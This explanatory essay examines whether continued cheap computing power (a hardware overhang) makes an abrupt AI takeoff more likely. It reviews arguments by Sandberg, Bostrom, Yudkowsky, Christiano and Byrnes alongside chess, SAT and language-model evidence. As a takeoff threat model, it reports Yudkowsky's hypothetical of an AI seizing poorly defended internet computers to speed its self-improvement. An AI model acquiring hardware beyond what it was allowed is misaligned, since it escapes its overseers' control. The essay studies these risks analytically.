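# Hardware overhang: does continued Moore's law make a fast AI takeoff more likely?

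## What is a hardware overhang, and why would it make AI take off abruptly?

A hardware overhang exists if, when someone first works out the software for a powerful AI, the world already has far more computing power than that AI needs. The argument is that an overhang would speed up AI takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If computers keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence remains undiscovered, a late breakthrough can spread at once across a huge stock of existing machines, and AI's abilities would jump. A takeoff lasting days to months, rather than years or more, would leave governments and developers little time to react or to notice and correct mistakes.

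Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People also use the name loosely for the steady fall in the price of computation, which is the sense that matters for overhangs. Compute means computing power, counted in operations or in the chips that perform them. Algorithmic progress means software improvements that give the same performance with less compute. Training is building a model from data, and inference is running the finished model. The people who first wrote about overhangs compared the world's compute with the amount one finished AI needs for inference, and they wrote little about the compute needed to train it.

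### Three senses of the word

*Hardware overhang*, a reference entry by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, gives the narrowest definition of the term: a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software is developed. If the owners of that hardware switch it to running AI, many powerful systems will probably be running almost as soon as the first one. AI Impacts contrasts this with a case in which the software is developed while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so powerful AI stays costly and rare for a while.

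In a second sense of the term, the overhang comes from new algorithms that exploit existing computers far better than the old ones did. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of a benchmark problem in production planning, which computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounts for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. Over fifteen years, that is a doubling every 18 months from hardware and about every 12 months from software. If the later algorithms would have run on the older machines, the computers of 1988 could have solved the problem tens of thousands of times faster than they did. But that speedup took fifteen years to arrive, so the example is better evidence that an overhang can be large than that it can be released suddenly.

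The third sense, pause overhang, is the compute that accumulates while AI development is paused and that developers can use when it resumes.

The number of AIs the world can run is the compute available divided by the compute each one needs. Cheaper chips increase the available compute, and better algorithms reduce how much each AI needs. A pause keeps developers from using the available compute while it continues to grow.

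### The argument of 2010

The clearest early account of the link between Moore's law and an abrupt takeoff is Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), which responds to an older forecast. Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and others had reasoned that exponential progress in chips would deliver cheap processing power beyond that of the human brain within several decades. They expected the software for human-level AI to follow probably within two decades of that, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg examine the weak step in this argument, from having the hardware to having the software. By "singularity" they mean an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each generation speeds up the next. "Software-limited" means that AI is held back by a lack of ideas rather than a lack of compute.

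The day after they presented the argument at a conference in Munich, Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, set out how it runs. It starts from the claim that good hardware does not readily turn into good software. Faster machines had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, and they had let researchers use larger datasets, but software improvements often brought the bigger jumps. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, and nothing comparable had happened to machine intelligence. (This was a judgement of 2010, before large neural networks showed how much performance extra compute could buy.)

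Sandberg's explanation is a serial bottleneck. AI requires algorithmic inventions, which are rare and hard to speed up. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot match one thousand working on the same problem for ten, and experiments that depend on earlier results cannot be designed until those results are in. So progress is slow and intermittent, and may be hard to predict.

Chips keep improving even if no one has written a program for a human-level mind. At some point an affordable computer becomes powerful enough to run that program if it existed, and affordable computers keep getting more powerful after that.

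The last premise is Sandberg's assumption that a running AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the amount of fast hardware available to it, whether that hardware increases its speed, its intellectual power or the number of copies. Greater effective intelligence then makes the intelligence explosion bigger and faster.

These premises lead to two possible futures. In the early one, the software turns out to be easy, and the first human-level AI appears as soon as the hardware permits, on the largest system its builders can afford (Sandberg imagines the future counterpart of a top supercomputer or of Google's servers). Hardly any compute is left for a second copy, so the explosion is gradual, at first growing only as fast as hardware does. In the late one, the software is hard, and by the time it is ready, the hardware has long since passed the necessary level. The builders can immediately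 run many copies, or a very fast or very big version, so the explosion is sharp.

Sandberg adds that it is "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity". People who expect a smooth takeoff expect little spare hardware when the software arrives, but if AI comes late and chips improve all along, decades of spare hardware will have built up. A takeoff could still be both late and smooth if Moore's law ends and slow hardware progress is what delays AI, if extra hardware adds little to a finished AI, or if the software comes in many partial versions, each useful enough to take up the machines free at the time. The last possibility seems the most natural, because the argument for an abrupt takeoff depends on software that is nearly worthless until the final insight and fully capable just after it.

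The argument also assumes that more hardware does little for AI before the breakthrough, which is why AI is late, but that doubling the hardware afterwards doubles effective intelligence. These assumptions are consistent, since a program without the right algorithm may gain almost nothing from a bigger machine while a program with it gains a lot. But the abruptness comes entirely from this sudden change in the returns on hardware. If the returns instead rise gradually as algorithms improve, the takeoff should be gentler.

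The same logic applies to whole brain emulation, the proposal to scan a human brain and run it as software. Sandberg thought it would be safer if the first to arrive were an emulation limited by hardware rather than a late AI. But if neuroscience turned out to be the bottleneck, computing power would build up in the same way. Sandberg worried that any late, abrupt arrival would find most societies unprepared, and that developers would have strong incentives to get there first and compromise on safety. Sandberg also raised the idea of deliberately slowing Moore's law, but asked who would want to.

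### How many copies?

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) restate the argument briefly in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. They suppose that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult". Once the software exists, AIs could copy themselves across the available hardware until they outnumber humans, and they might think thousands or millions of times faster.

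The size of the surplus is easy to work out for a fixed budget. Let *T* be the number of years between the date when that budget first buys one machine able to run a human-level AI and the date when the software arrives. Let *h* be the number of years in which the price of compute halves. On the day of arrival the budget runs

*N* = 2^(*T*/*h*) copies.

With a halving time of two years and a delay of 20 years, the exponent is 10 and *N* is 1,024. With a halving time of 2.5 years, the exponent is 8 and *N* is 256. The table also includes a halving time of 18 months, which matches the version of Moore's law in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

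| Delay before the software arrives | Price halves every 1.5 years | Price halves every 2 years | Price halves every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 years | about 100 | 32 | 16 |
| 20 years | about 10,000 | 1,024 | 256 |
| 30 years | about 1 million | about 33,000 | about 4,100 |

The result is very sensitive to both inputs. Over 20 years, lengthening the halving time from two years to two and a half reduces the number of copies by three quarters.

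An overhang causes a one-time jump in the amount of AI labour but doesn't change how fast it grows afterwards. In the same calculation, with no delay, the project runs one copy on the first day, two after two years and a thousand after twenty. With a 20-year delay, it runs a thousand copies on the first day, and the number still doubles every two years. Growth would keep accelerating only if the AIs' work helped produce better AI.

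Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a recent version of the hardware overhang idea, which starts with an AI that can automate AI research. Soon after such an AI exists, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. These automated researchers could then make AI more capable by improving its software, without new hardware.

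This argument depends on more copies or more speed producing more capability. If the work divides neatly, a thousand copies of a competent worker do a thousand days of work in a day, or about two years and nine months of one worker's time. Shulman and Sandberg's premise gives a reason for doubt. If ten thousand human researchers cannot do ten years of work in one because the steps have to happen in order, then ten thousand copies of an AI researcher face the same difficulty. Speed helps more, because a faster mind gets through the thinking between steps sooner, though it still has to wait for slow experiments. But cheap compute provides copies more reliably than speed, because more processors make a single mind faster only to the extent that its program can split its work among them. A late arrival of AI therefore makes takeoff most abrupt if the AI runs fast, and less abrupt if all the extra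 hardware goes into running more copies at ordinary speed.

### Yudkowsky: hardware as fuel

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) treats self-improvement as the main cause of an abrupt takeoff, and hardware as one of the things that can start or fuel that self-improvement. The paper compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which *k* is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows if *k* is even slightly above one. In the first man-made critical reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. For AI, *k* is the return on reinvested thinking, or how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

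More hardware can push *k* past the critical threshold. Adding identical bricks to a uranium pile eventually makes it critical, because each neutron then has more uranium to hit on its way out. Likewise, more compute increases the benefit of every improvement to an AI's code, since the better code runs on more machines. Yudkowsky worries that an incautious group, excited by early results, could take an AI design that can already improve itself a little and run it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. He sees very little way to estimate the probability of this.

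In 2008 he had already described such a windfall in more detail. In his example, an AI on a thousand processors improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents computing capacity legally. Even if ten thousand times the compute makes its self-improvement only ten times faster, the fifty years shrink to five, and each improvement makes the next come sooner. Human brain size, he noted, grew about fivefold in five million years of evolution, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He also suspected a subtler overhang in the speed of single processors, because chips perform billions of steps a second while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. Getting AI right could suddenly let high-level thought run at chip speed.

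Yudkowsky nonetheless rejects forecasting by Moore's law. In the 2013 paper he calls attempts to predict AI's arrival from hardware curves "entirely pointless", because each advance in algorithms changes what a given amount of hardware can do, so there is no fixed threshold for the curve to cross. He gives the example of Moravec, who estimated the brain's equivalent at about a hundred teraflops, or 10^14 operations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, several years earlier than Moravec had predicted, but human-level AI did not follow at that point. The hardware requirement also affects the copies calculation, where *T* runs from the date when hardware becomes sufficient. An overhang had begun to build at the supercomputer scale by 2008 if Moravec's figure was right, but not if the true requirement is a thousand times higher.

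Yudkowsky's fast takeoff doesn't require chips to keep improving while it happens. He supposes that an AI can make large gains from the compute it already has or can rent quickly, without waiting for a new chip factory. He notes that an investment that returns 1.001-fold in an hour is far better than one that returns a hundredfold in a year, if the gains can be reinvested immediately, because the hourly return compounds to more than 6,000-fold over a year. The AI would therefore improve its code first, buy processor time second and leave the next generation of chips for later. Past progress in chips still matters because it determines how much hardware the AI can rent or seize. But Yudkowsky expects most of the gains to come from software, and he thinks better algorithms also mattered more than size in human evolution, when brains only quadrupled in size.

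### Bostrom: hardware as low resistance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the overhang a regular place in a general model of takeoff, in the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*. His categories differ a little from the usual ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries, so a takeoff of three months is moderate for Bostrom where others would call it fast. The model is one equation:

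rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given amount of effort. Intelligence rises quickly if optimization power is high, recalcitrance is low, or both.

A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance, the difficulty of making an AI more intelligent. A team with a human-level AI can improve its algorithms, its content (what it knows) or its hardware. Bostrom finds it hard to judge how difficult improving the algorithms would be, but he describes a case much like Shulman and Sandberg's, in which programmers take a long time to find one key insight and the AI might then leap from below human level to radically above it. Hardware looks easier to improve. In the short run, twice the money buys twice the computers, and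 a system that first runs on a personal computer could be given thousands of times as much hardware for a million dollars. Custom chips might add another factor of 10 to 100. Over a longer period, the price of compute would rise as digital minds used up the world's existing capacity, then fall as manufacturers built new plants and the technology advanced.

In this scheme, a hardware overhang means that enough compute already exists to run vast numbers of copies of an AI at great speed, so resistance drops just as the system reaches human level. Bostrom also describes a possible content overhang, the stock of human writing that a newly capable AI could read in weeks. He thinks the resistance of software might be even lower than that of hardware.

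He argues that a fast takeoff could also happen with constant or even moderately rising recalcitrance if optimization power grows quickly enough, and he gives two reasons why it would grow. People would pour money and talent into a system that had reached human level. Later, the system might pass what he calls the crossover, after which it would do most of the work of improving itself.

Bostrom illustrates the crossover with some simple mathematics. Write *I* for the system's intelligence, and suppose that resistance falls in inverse proportion to it. A constant outside effort *c* then gives

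d*I*/d*t* = *cI*,

which is ordinary exponential growth. Bostrom sets the doubling time at 18 months, roughly the historical pace of Moore's law combined with software advances. At the crossover the system contributes as much effort as everyone outside it, and the equation becomes

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*.

After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain comes within 17.9 months, and the formula goes to infinity at 18 months. Real systems would hit physical limits first, and Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration. The model also gives a second way Moore's law could affect takeoff speed, separate from any stockpile of chips, because the time from crossover to infinity equals the doubling time before crossover. If AI had been doubling every three years, going from crossover to infinity would take three years in this model.

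In Bostrom's account, the overhang lowers resistance around human level and also lets the feedback loop run without waiting for physical construction. If each round of improvement requires new factories, growth can be no faster than they can be built. If the system can draw on software improvements, or on content and hardware that already exist, Bostrom thinks the doubling time could in some scenarios be a matter of seconds. His argument still depends more on self-improvement than on the overhang. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, reconstructs the chapter's argument in ten steps. The hardware surplus supports just one of them, the premise that recalcitrance will fall or hold steady as AI reaches human level. Most of the other steps concern optimization power and the crossover.

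Bostrom's hardware argument depends on compute still being cheap to expand when AI reaches human level. In 2014, a small project could easily raise its compute a thousandfold by spending more, or raise it by waiting a few years for prices to fall. But the first human-level AI might instead come from a large project on expensive supercomputers that nobody can scale up cheaply, and Moore's law might have ended by then. Partly for this reason, Bostrom does not rule out a slow takeoff, though he thinks a fast or moderate one is more likely.

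## Do the evidence and the objections leave the argument standing?

### New software on old chips

An overhang can be measured in chess, because ratings put programs and people on the same scale. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke estimated how little computing power a modern program would have needed to play as well.

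hippke ran about 10,000 matches with Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess engines, while limiting how many positions it could examine. Its rating fell from about 3,400 on a modern machine to Kasparov's 2,850 at roughly 68 million instructions per second. A 486 desktop processor that went on sale in 1994 manages about 70 million. So with the right program, a home computer could have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue did. At its widest, the gap between Stockfish and the engines of the day was slightly more than ten years of progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

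These figures are estimates, because hippke inferred the old processor's performance from benchmarks instead of running the engine on one, and gave the engine more memory than a 1994 machine might have had. The advantage shrank on older 386 computers, since a very slow machine can't do much with any algorithm. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, the basis of today's AI, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000, and larger networks might not run on old machines.

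A year later hippke ran the opposite test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster over the same eight years. Software therefore contributed a doubling every 19 months and hardware one every 32 months, though hippke tested only very fast games.

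Fichte, Hecher and Szeider used real old hardware in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020). A SAT solver looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula, a problem with many industrial uses. They ran three old and three modern solvers on a Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019, using the same 200 problems and allowing 15 minutes for each. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

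| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

Solvers with two decades of improvements did slightly better on the old computer than the old solvers did on a computer two decades newer. But Fichte and colleagues see no clear winner, because each group of solvers collectively solved 124 problems.

The table also shows that modern software solved 41 more problems than old software on the old computer and 111 more on the new one. MapleSat19, which won the main solver competition of 2019, solved the most problems on the new computer, 195, but only 77 on the old one, fewer than either of the other modern solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers tuned it closely to modern chips. Later ideas therefore can't always bring their full benefit on old hardware.

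The chess and SAT results make it plausible that existing machines could do far more than anyone knows how to make them do. They provide little evidence about whether the improvement would come suddenly, since both kinds of program improved over many releases. They also measure only the compute needed to run the better software, and finding it may take much more. The Stockfish team develops its engine by playing new versions against old ones, so programmers in 1994 might have lacked the compute to discover a program that their computers could have run.

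### Would the jump last?

An overhang increases the amount of AI labour once and leaves its later growth rate alone, as the calculation of copies showed. One reply is that the extra labour could go into improving AI. A simple model of this appears in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, which takes it from work by Erdil and colleagues. If AI does all the research and the stock of compute *c* stays fixed, software efficiency *A* grows as

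d*A*/d*t* = *θc*^*λ* *A*^*γ*, where *γ* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

Here *θ* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Without any new chips, growth keeps accelerating if *λ*/*β* is above one and slows down if it is below one.

The stock of compute has no effect on *λ*/*β*, so in this model an overhang can't turn a fading feedback loop into an explosion. Yudkowsky's comparison with a uranium pile implies that it can. A larger stock does make everything happen sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI, assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, which corresponds to *λ* = 1/2. With that value, a hundredfold overhang would compress ten years of software progress into one.

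Nobody knows whether the ratio is above or below one. Erdil and colleagues estimated 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimates for four other fields, including computer vision, were above one, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it overestimates growth. A more detailed model in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) produced a self-sustaining explosion at fixed compute in 49% of simulations. The biggest source of uncertainty was how fast AI research becomes more compute-efficient.

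Growth after the jump could be fast even without such a feedback loop. In the conservative scenario of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), training runs stop getting larger when AI reaches parity with humans, and AI doesn't speed up its own software progress. Total AI research effort still grows about fivefold a year for a decade, because developers keep adding chips for inference and making models run more efficiently.

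### Would a slightly worse AI use up the slack first?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects AI progress to become very fast, but without a sudden jump at human level. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that uses the world's chips very well, someone will probably build one that uses them fairly well. Its owners will already have spread it across the available machines, so the better AI will replace something almost as good. Byrnes (2025) rejects this view in *Foom & Doom 1* but states it clearly: if scale, speed and copying are easy ways to make AI more competent, developers will use them before AI reaches human level, to make up for their systems' other weaknesses.

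AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes a similar point using the example of an audio player. Anyone can copy a new player onto millions of computers immediately, but on each computer it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can amplify a jump that has another cause, but AI Impacts finds it hard to see how copying could create one.

But the slightly worse AI might be useless because it lacks one crucial insight. Nobody would then fill data centres with it, so all the spare hardware would be left for the later AI. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the disagreements about AI risk, calls this a case of "missing gears". Its example is whole brain emulation, where 99% of the work presumably yields far less than 99% of the ability. A large jump is also possible if only a few breakthroughs remain, since each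 would then account for much of the remaining progress.

So the disagreement is about what kind of software will be the last thing needed for advanced AI. Language models fit Christiano's picture well, because successive generations have been useful enough to run on a large scale and pay for more chips, while brain emulation would fit the original argument better.

### How rare are large jumps?

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a search of 38 technological trends for events that brought more than a century's worth of progress, at the previous rate, all at once. The search found ten, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph, or about one per thousand years of any given trend. The rate for an arbitrary technology is probably lower, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But these large jumps accounted for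 about 14% of progress in the trends studied, and they were more common than Grace had expected.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, looks a lot like the release of an overhang. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the ocean, because none could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so. Once one could, those years of gains affected the record all at once, and the crossing was about four times as fast as the best passenger liners. The same thing happened with the first intercontinental missiles in 1957. Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the missile jump. An AI overhang would be harder to predict, because people can track the price of chips but not how far off an undiscovered idea is.

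DeepMind uses this record to support its assumption of "approximate continuity", that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort. It also cites evidence from language models, including a study that predicted average scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in compute. DeepMind found only a few cases in which accuracy on a task rose from chance to above 90% in one step, and the two it describes involved roughly ten times as much training compute or more.

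This evidence counts against the sudden insight that the overhang argument needs. It counts less against fast progress after that insight, because the assumption is about progress relative to inputs, not time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that automated research could greatly increase research effort and so cause a large jump in progress relative to calendar time. Running a thousand copies of an AI researcher on idle chips would increase research effort in this way. DeepMind also says that the historical record may be a poor guide after a big enough paradigm change, which is what people who expect an overhang worry about.

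### Do the best algorithms need large computers?

The original argument treats software as a separate bottleneck that extra hardware does little to relieve. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest article for the research group Epoch AI, gives evidence that software and hardware are closely linked. Josephson's team reviewed the main improvements in language models since 2017 and tested several on a small model with 165 million parameters. They measured each improvement by how much extra compute a developer would need to get the same result without it.

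Three improvements that work at any scale together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gave a gain of 10 to 50 times, but only at large scale. Josephson roughly estimates that improvements that depend on scale account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far. Some of these improvements do nothing for a small model or even make it worse, so a researcher without much compute could try the right idea and discard it.

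If this pattern continues, software can't fall very far behind hardware, because more hardware lets researchers find better software. The AI strategy researcher Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer training runs are now near the frontier. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of top-end chips, which is enough to reveal effects that appear only at scale. The team's own tests can't settle this, because they used one small model and left out training after the initial phase.

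In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume the extreme case, in which algorithmic progress depends only on the compute available for experiments. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so the model isn't evidence against one.

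The link between hardware and software weakens the case for a decades-long overhang, but it still allows a smaller one. Researchers who suddenly get far more compute might quickly find a series of algorithms that they couldn't test before.

### Is there an overhang now?

AI developers have been putting cheap chips to use rather than letting them pile up while waiting for an insight. DeepMind cites an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, doubling every six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes the same doubling time for the total stock of installed compute.

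Moore's law explains only a small part of this growth. If the price of compute halves every two years, cheaper chips provide half a doubling a year, a quarter of the two doublings observed. If the price halves every two and a half years, their share of the growth falls to a fifth. Larger budgets, longer training runs and better use of the chips must provide the rest.

This looks more like Sandberg's early scenario than his late one. In the early scenario, the first human-level AI appears on the largest system its builders can afford. Developers have little unused computing power left to put into training. But training a model takes far more computation than running it for a short time, so a developer that has just finished training has a large surplus of computing power for inference.

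The size of this surplus follows from two standard approximations. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens (pieces of words) takes about 6*ND* operations, and generating one token takes about 2*N*. If training lasts *t* seconds, the cluster performs 6*ND*/*t* operations a second, and the same cluster can then generate

(6*ND*/*t*) / 2*N* = 3*D*/*t* tokens a second.

The size of the model cancels out. If training uses 30 trillion tokens and takes 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the result is about 10 million tokens a second, enough to run a million copies at 10 tokens a second each.

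Chips usually run a model less efficiently than they train it, because generating text one token at a time leaves much of their capacity idle. The estimate assumes the two are equally efficient. If running the model were a fifth as efficient, the cluster would run about 200,000 copies instead of a million. The amount of work the copies finish also depends on how long the AI has to think. If the first AI to match a human researcher needs a thousand tokens for every token of finished work, a million copies would finish only as much as a thousand copies that didn't need to think first.

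Any language model trained this way starts out with enough hardware to run a huge number of copies, and so did the slightly weaker model before it. AI Impacts objects, as it does with the audio player, that this surplus matters for takeoff only if the new model is much better than the last. But a developer whose model crossed an important threshold in one training run, for example from assisting researchers to replacing them, could put the equivalent of a large research institute to work within days.

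### A brain in a box

Byrnes argues that a much larger overhang is building up unnoticed. He expects superintelligence to come from a method closer to how the human brain learns, and never from language models. As evidence that such a method exists, he points to the cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a small genome to specify. Humans invented farming, science and computers with that same design, unmodified.

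He guesses that about one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to train an AI of this kind and to run it at a person's level of ability and speed. If he is right, the chips bought for language models would be far more than such an AI needs. DeepMind cites a projection that 100 million chips of the H100 class, which are more powerful than gaming GPUs, could be available for a single training run in 2030. Even at one AI per chip, they would run 100 million human-level AIs.

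Byrnes thinks brain-like AI would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years. Once it does anything impressive, he expects it to need at most about 30 person-years of further research. Language models acquire useful abilities early by imitating human text, but a brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch. Most of the difficulty would therefore come before anyone found it useful, much as a game-playing program that teaches itself takes a long time to reach the level of a skilled player and then quickly surpasses it. He therefore replies to Christiano that the slightly worse AI would exist, but hardly anyone would want to run it. He thinks the takeoff would be abrupt even if the AI did nothing to improve itself.

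DeepMind gives several reasons to expect the current approach to continue. That approach has most of the money and expertise, its progress discourages investment in rivals, and no mature alternative shows similar promise. These are good reasons to think a new method is unlikely to take over soon, but they are a weaker reply to the overhang argument, because neglect could leave such a method undiscovered while chips accumulate.

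The better reply combines the record of past algorithms with Christiano's objection. The largest known gains in language models have needed a lot of compute, and Byrnes's method would have to be a large exception to that pattern. In a note added in July 2026, he answers that the pattern comes from language models' dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like AI wouldn't share. A partial version of his method might also be useful much earlier than he expects. He allows that one could be profitable in robotics, and profits would attract researchers and hardware before the method reached human level.

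Existing AI would also make the jump smaller. Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, comparable to search engines and programming software. If they can instead do original research, they may help find a brain-like method, which would then have to overtake much stronger AI already using the chips. Byrnes's scenario is most dangerous if language models stop improving after companies have built the data centres for them, since a new method could then take over the hardware with little competition.

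## Does the argument favour slower chips or faster AI?

If a large overhang is dangerous, slowing hardware progress or finishing the software sooner could keep it small. Sandberg suggested both in *Why early singularities are softer*. If AI research kept disappointing people apart from an occasional big advance, that would suggest that software was the bottleneck, and the world would need institutions ready for a late breakthrough. Those institutions might limit arms races or even slow Moore's law, but Sandberg expected few people to build such protections against something that seemed so unlikely. The alternative was to remove the software limits early, while hardware was still scarce, but if that were easy, somebody would already have done it. Slowing Moore's law would also hinder Sandberg's fallback, an early brain emulation, which needs a great deal of computing power.

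The argument supports slower chips more directly than faster AI. If software is the bottleneck, slower chips mean a smaller overhang whenever the breakthrough comes. Speeding up AI development makes the takeoff gentler only if a further condition holds. Nobody could be confident that it held in 2023, when the head of a leading AI company used the argument.

### What faster chips cost

Bostrom thinks faster hardware progress is probably bad on balance. *Superintelligence 27*, another set of notes from the reading group on his book, summarises his reasons from chapter 14. Better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner. It also lets developers rely more on brute force, with less understanding of what they are building. A bigger overhang makes the intelligence explosion faster, which gives people less chance to respond during it or to limit how much hardware an AI can reach. Cheap computing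 power also helps small projects, which are less likely to be careful about safety, compete with large ones.

Bostrom sees one advantage in a faster intelligence explosion, which is that a single project is more likely to get so far ahead that it has no rivals. He considers a world of competing AI powers worse. But if cheap hardware has also let small projects compete, the project that gets ahead could be a careless one.

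Two of these harms depend on opposite assumptions. More hardware mainly adds to the overhang if software is the bottleneck, and mainly brings AI forward if hardware is. Faster chips therefore do some harm in either case, so Bostrom's conclusion doesn't depend on which one is the bottleneck.

It does require waiting to be fairly safe. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in the same notes, questions this with the "Great Filter" argument. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of another civilisation, so some step between a star forming and a civilisation colonising space must be extremely hard. If that step still lies ahead of humanity, it probably isn't a runaway AI, because an AI that spread through space would be as visible as the civilisation that built it. Other dangers would then be worse than they look, and delaying AI would mean facing them for longer without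 its help. This objection is speculative, since the hard step could just as well be the origin of life.

Bostrom also weighs the interests of future generations. People who care mainly about those alive today have more reason to want faster progress, because advanced technology might save some of those people from dying in the next century.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that building AI requires a minimum level of understanding, which falls as hardware improves, rather than a minimum amount of hardware. Natural selection is the extreme case of brute force, since it produced human intelligence through a vast amount of trial and error, without any understanding. More compute therefore makes AI easier to build, but Yudkowsky sees no obvious reason why it would make AI easier to build safely. Moore's law makes it easier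 to reach the outcome he most wants to avoid, in which people build AI but fail to make it safe.

Compute has turned out to help safety research more than this suggests. OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* reports that the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. But it adds that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to increase. Yudkowsky's worry requires only that compute help developers build AI more than it helps them control it.

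### Could anyone slow them down?

Since 2023 Yudkowsky has called for strict international limits on large computing clusters, but in 2008 he saw little point in restricting supercomputers, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". He also expected AI researchers to fight such limits. Computers were already everywhere, so he thought only a lack of knowledge was preventing dangerous AI. He compared this to a world where cars and ships ran on enriched uranium before anyone had thought of a chain reaction.

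The essayist Gwern is more optimistic in *Slowing Moore's Law* that chip progress could be slowed. Fewer than 14 companies do most of the world's chip manufacturing, and the number shrinks as the technology advances. Twenty companies could make chips at the old 130-nanometre standard, but only five could at 20 to 22 nanometres. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC planned one factory at a cost of $26 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project in 2012 dollars. Plants this large can use 60 megawatts of power and are very hard to hide. Gwern thinks terrorists could do little lasting damage to the industry, but a government or coalition of governments could hold it back.

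Accidents show how easy it is to disrupt hardware production. In 2010 a power interruption of about 0.07 seconds at a Toshiba memory plant reduced world output of flash memory by 7.5% for the quarter. The 2011 floods in Thailand hit a quarter of the world's hard drive manufacturing capacity. Gwern estimates that they delayed the fall in storage prices by about two years, and prices did not catch up with the old trend afterwards. The floods may not be the only cause, because the industry was also merging into three companies.

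Slower chips would make a big difference over a long delay. If the price of compute halves every four years instead of every two, a budget that runs one copy of an AI today would run 32 copies after 20 years instead of 1,024. The effect on recent AI would have been much smaller, because cheaper chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in the largest training runs. Limits on factory output would do more than a slower fall in prices, since they would also restrict how many chips a growing budget could buy.

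Neither measure would remove the chips that people already own. If Byrnes is right that one gaming GPU is enough for a human-level AI, a huge overhang already exists, and controlling the factories would only stop it from growing.

Gwern also doesn't argue that anyone *should* slow Moore's law. The essay is about brain emulation, which some people consider dangerous and which depends heavily on hardware. Slower chips would make it more likely that AI written from scratch arrives first. Gwern writes that recommending a slowdown would require a very solid case, "a case I cannot make nor will make here". The policy would also do harm even if it worked, because slower economic growth leads to more deaths.

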